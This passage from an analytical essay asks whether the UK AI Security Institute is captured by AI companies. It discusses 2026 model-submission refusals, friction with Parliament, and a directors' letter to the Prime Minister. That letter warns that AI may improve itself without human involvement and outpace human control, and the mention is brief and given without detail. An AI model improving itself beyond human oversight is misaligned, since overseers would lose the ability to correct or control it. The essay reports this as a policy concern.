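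In the autumn of 2026 the public learned about refusals to submit models mainly from journalists. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), published on 25 September, described a further case as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

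These refusals came after years of good relations, including the institute's quick and widely cited work on Mythos. If the institute had been gentle with companies to keep its access, that strategy failed as soon as the White House asked the companies to hold back. The refusals are not good evidence that the institute was too tough either, since the White House's request is enough to explain them.

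The institute's relations with Parliament have also been awkward. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, complained on 7 September that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." The timing suggests disorganisation more than secrecy, because the institute had changed both its director and its parent department that summer. But the institute cannot publish much of its work, so it depends on private meetings like this one to show MPs that it is independent.

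By late October the political press was covering the institute's position between companies and regulators. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether it was still fit for purpose and described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. The following month the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called its work "invaluable", and named both voluntary cooperation and access to talent as things to protect and strengthen. The MPs saw a different weakness, that nothing obliges a company to act when its own safety assessment differs from the institute's. This is a problem with the law, and replacing every former DeepMind employee would not solve it.

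Some in the industry also trust the institute to evaluate them. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI business, told Mint's columnist that it would be "a good candidate" for one of the outside evaluators that AI companies were discussing. Suleyman wanted a range of evaluators, and any credible tester has to be acceptable to companies as long as access is voluntary, so his support doesn't necessarily mean that the institute is too comfortable for them, as a cynic might think.

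### The letter to the Prime Minister

In their letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026, the institute's directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also warned that AI companies were using their own systems to build the next ones, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reported a further warning that clear signs of this process might appear only after it had begun.

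At first sight this counts against capture. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rely on these techniques, and a body trying to protect those companies would have little reason to tell the Prime Minister that the techniques might not be good enough. Burnham also asked the institute to publish the letter, so the companies' customers could read it.

However, some heads of AI companies say similar things. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for risk assessments, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development, IBTimes UK reported. The institute cited warnings from AI companies that the technology might already be crossing safety thresholds, according to UA.News. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and 10 Downing Street said his view came from conversations with both the institute and the companies'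 leaders. There is no evidence that either man influenced the letter. But a Prime Minister who hears the same warning from the institute and the companies may think they are independent sources when they share many assumptions.

The letter therefore makes it less likely that the institute wanted to protect the companies' products, since an institute with that aim would probably not have written it. It does little to show whether the institute's staff shared the outlook of safety-minded people at the companies, because a fully independent institute that had looked at the evidence might well have written it too.

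The warning is also strongest about future systems. A company can agree that nobody knows how to control much more powerful AI and still sell its current AI. The reported passages do not name a company or describe a particular product as unsafe. A letter stating that one developer had released a model against the institute's advice would have been much better evidence of independence.

Others in the industry disagree with Amodei, however. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told Donald Trump in September that "we're not going to let that happen", referring to a slowdown that might help China catch up, according to Mint. Trump had dismissed the need for any guardrail except a strong president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The letter put the institute closer to Anthropic than to Nvidia or the White House. Critics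 who think that talk of catastrophe helps the leading labs will see this as a sign of capture, while people who think the danger is real will see it as the institute doing its job. The letter cannot settle their disagreement, which is about the risk itself.

The institute also had its own interest in giving alarming advice, which tends to bring an expert body more money and attention. In the Budget shortly before the letter, the government had already committed another £500 million to testing advanced AI, cyber defences and protecting public services. That interest could lead the institute to exaggerate, which is a different fault from going easy on companies. Its directors did at least say they were highly uncertain.

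The letter is even weaker evidence about the people who came from DeepMind. De Zoete and Burnikell signed it, and neither man's official biography lists a job at an AI company. Irving was only an adviser by then. His views about the limits of safety techniques may have persisted in the institute's research, but the public record does not show who drafted the letter.

A better test may come before the next G20 meeting in Miami, when the institute is due to publish details of new international standards for AI safety. If governments adopt them, the institute will be much closer to making rules, and Stigler's older worry will apply to it directly. The largest companies might welcome standards that only they can afford to meet. In 2024 the peers asked the government to consult publicly on proposed technical standards and to measure how new ones affect competition. Following that advice would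 help, because smaller developers and outside critics could then object before the standards took effect.
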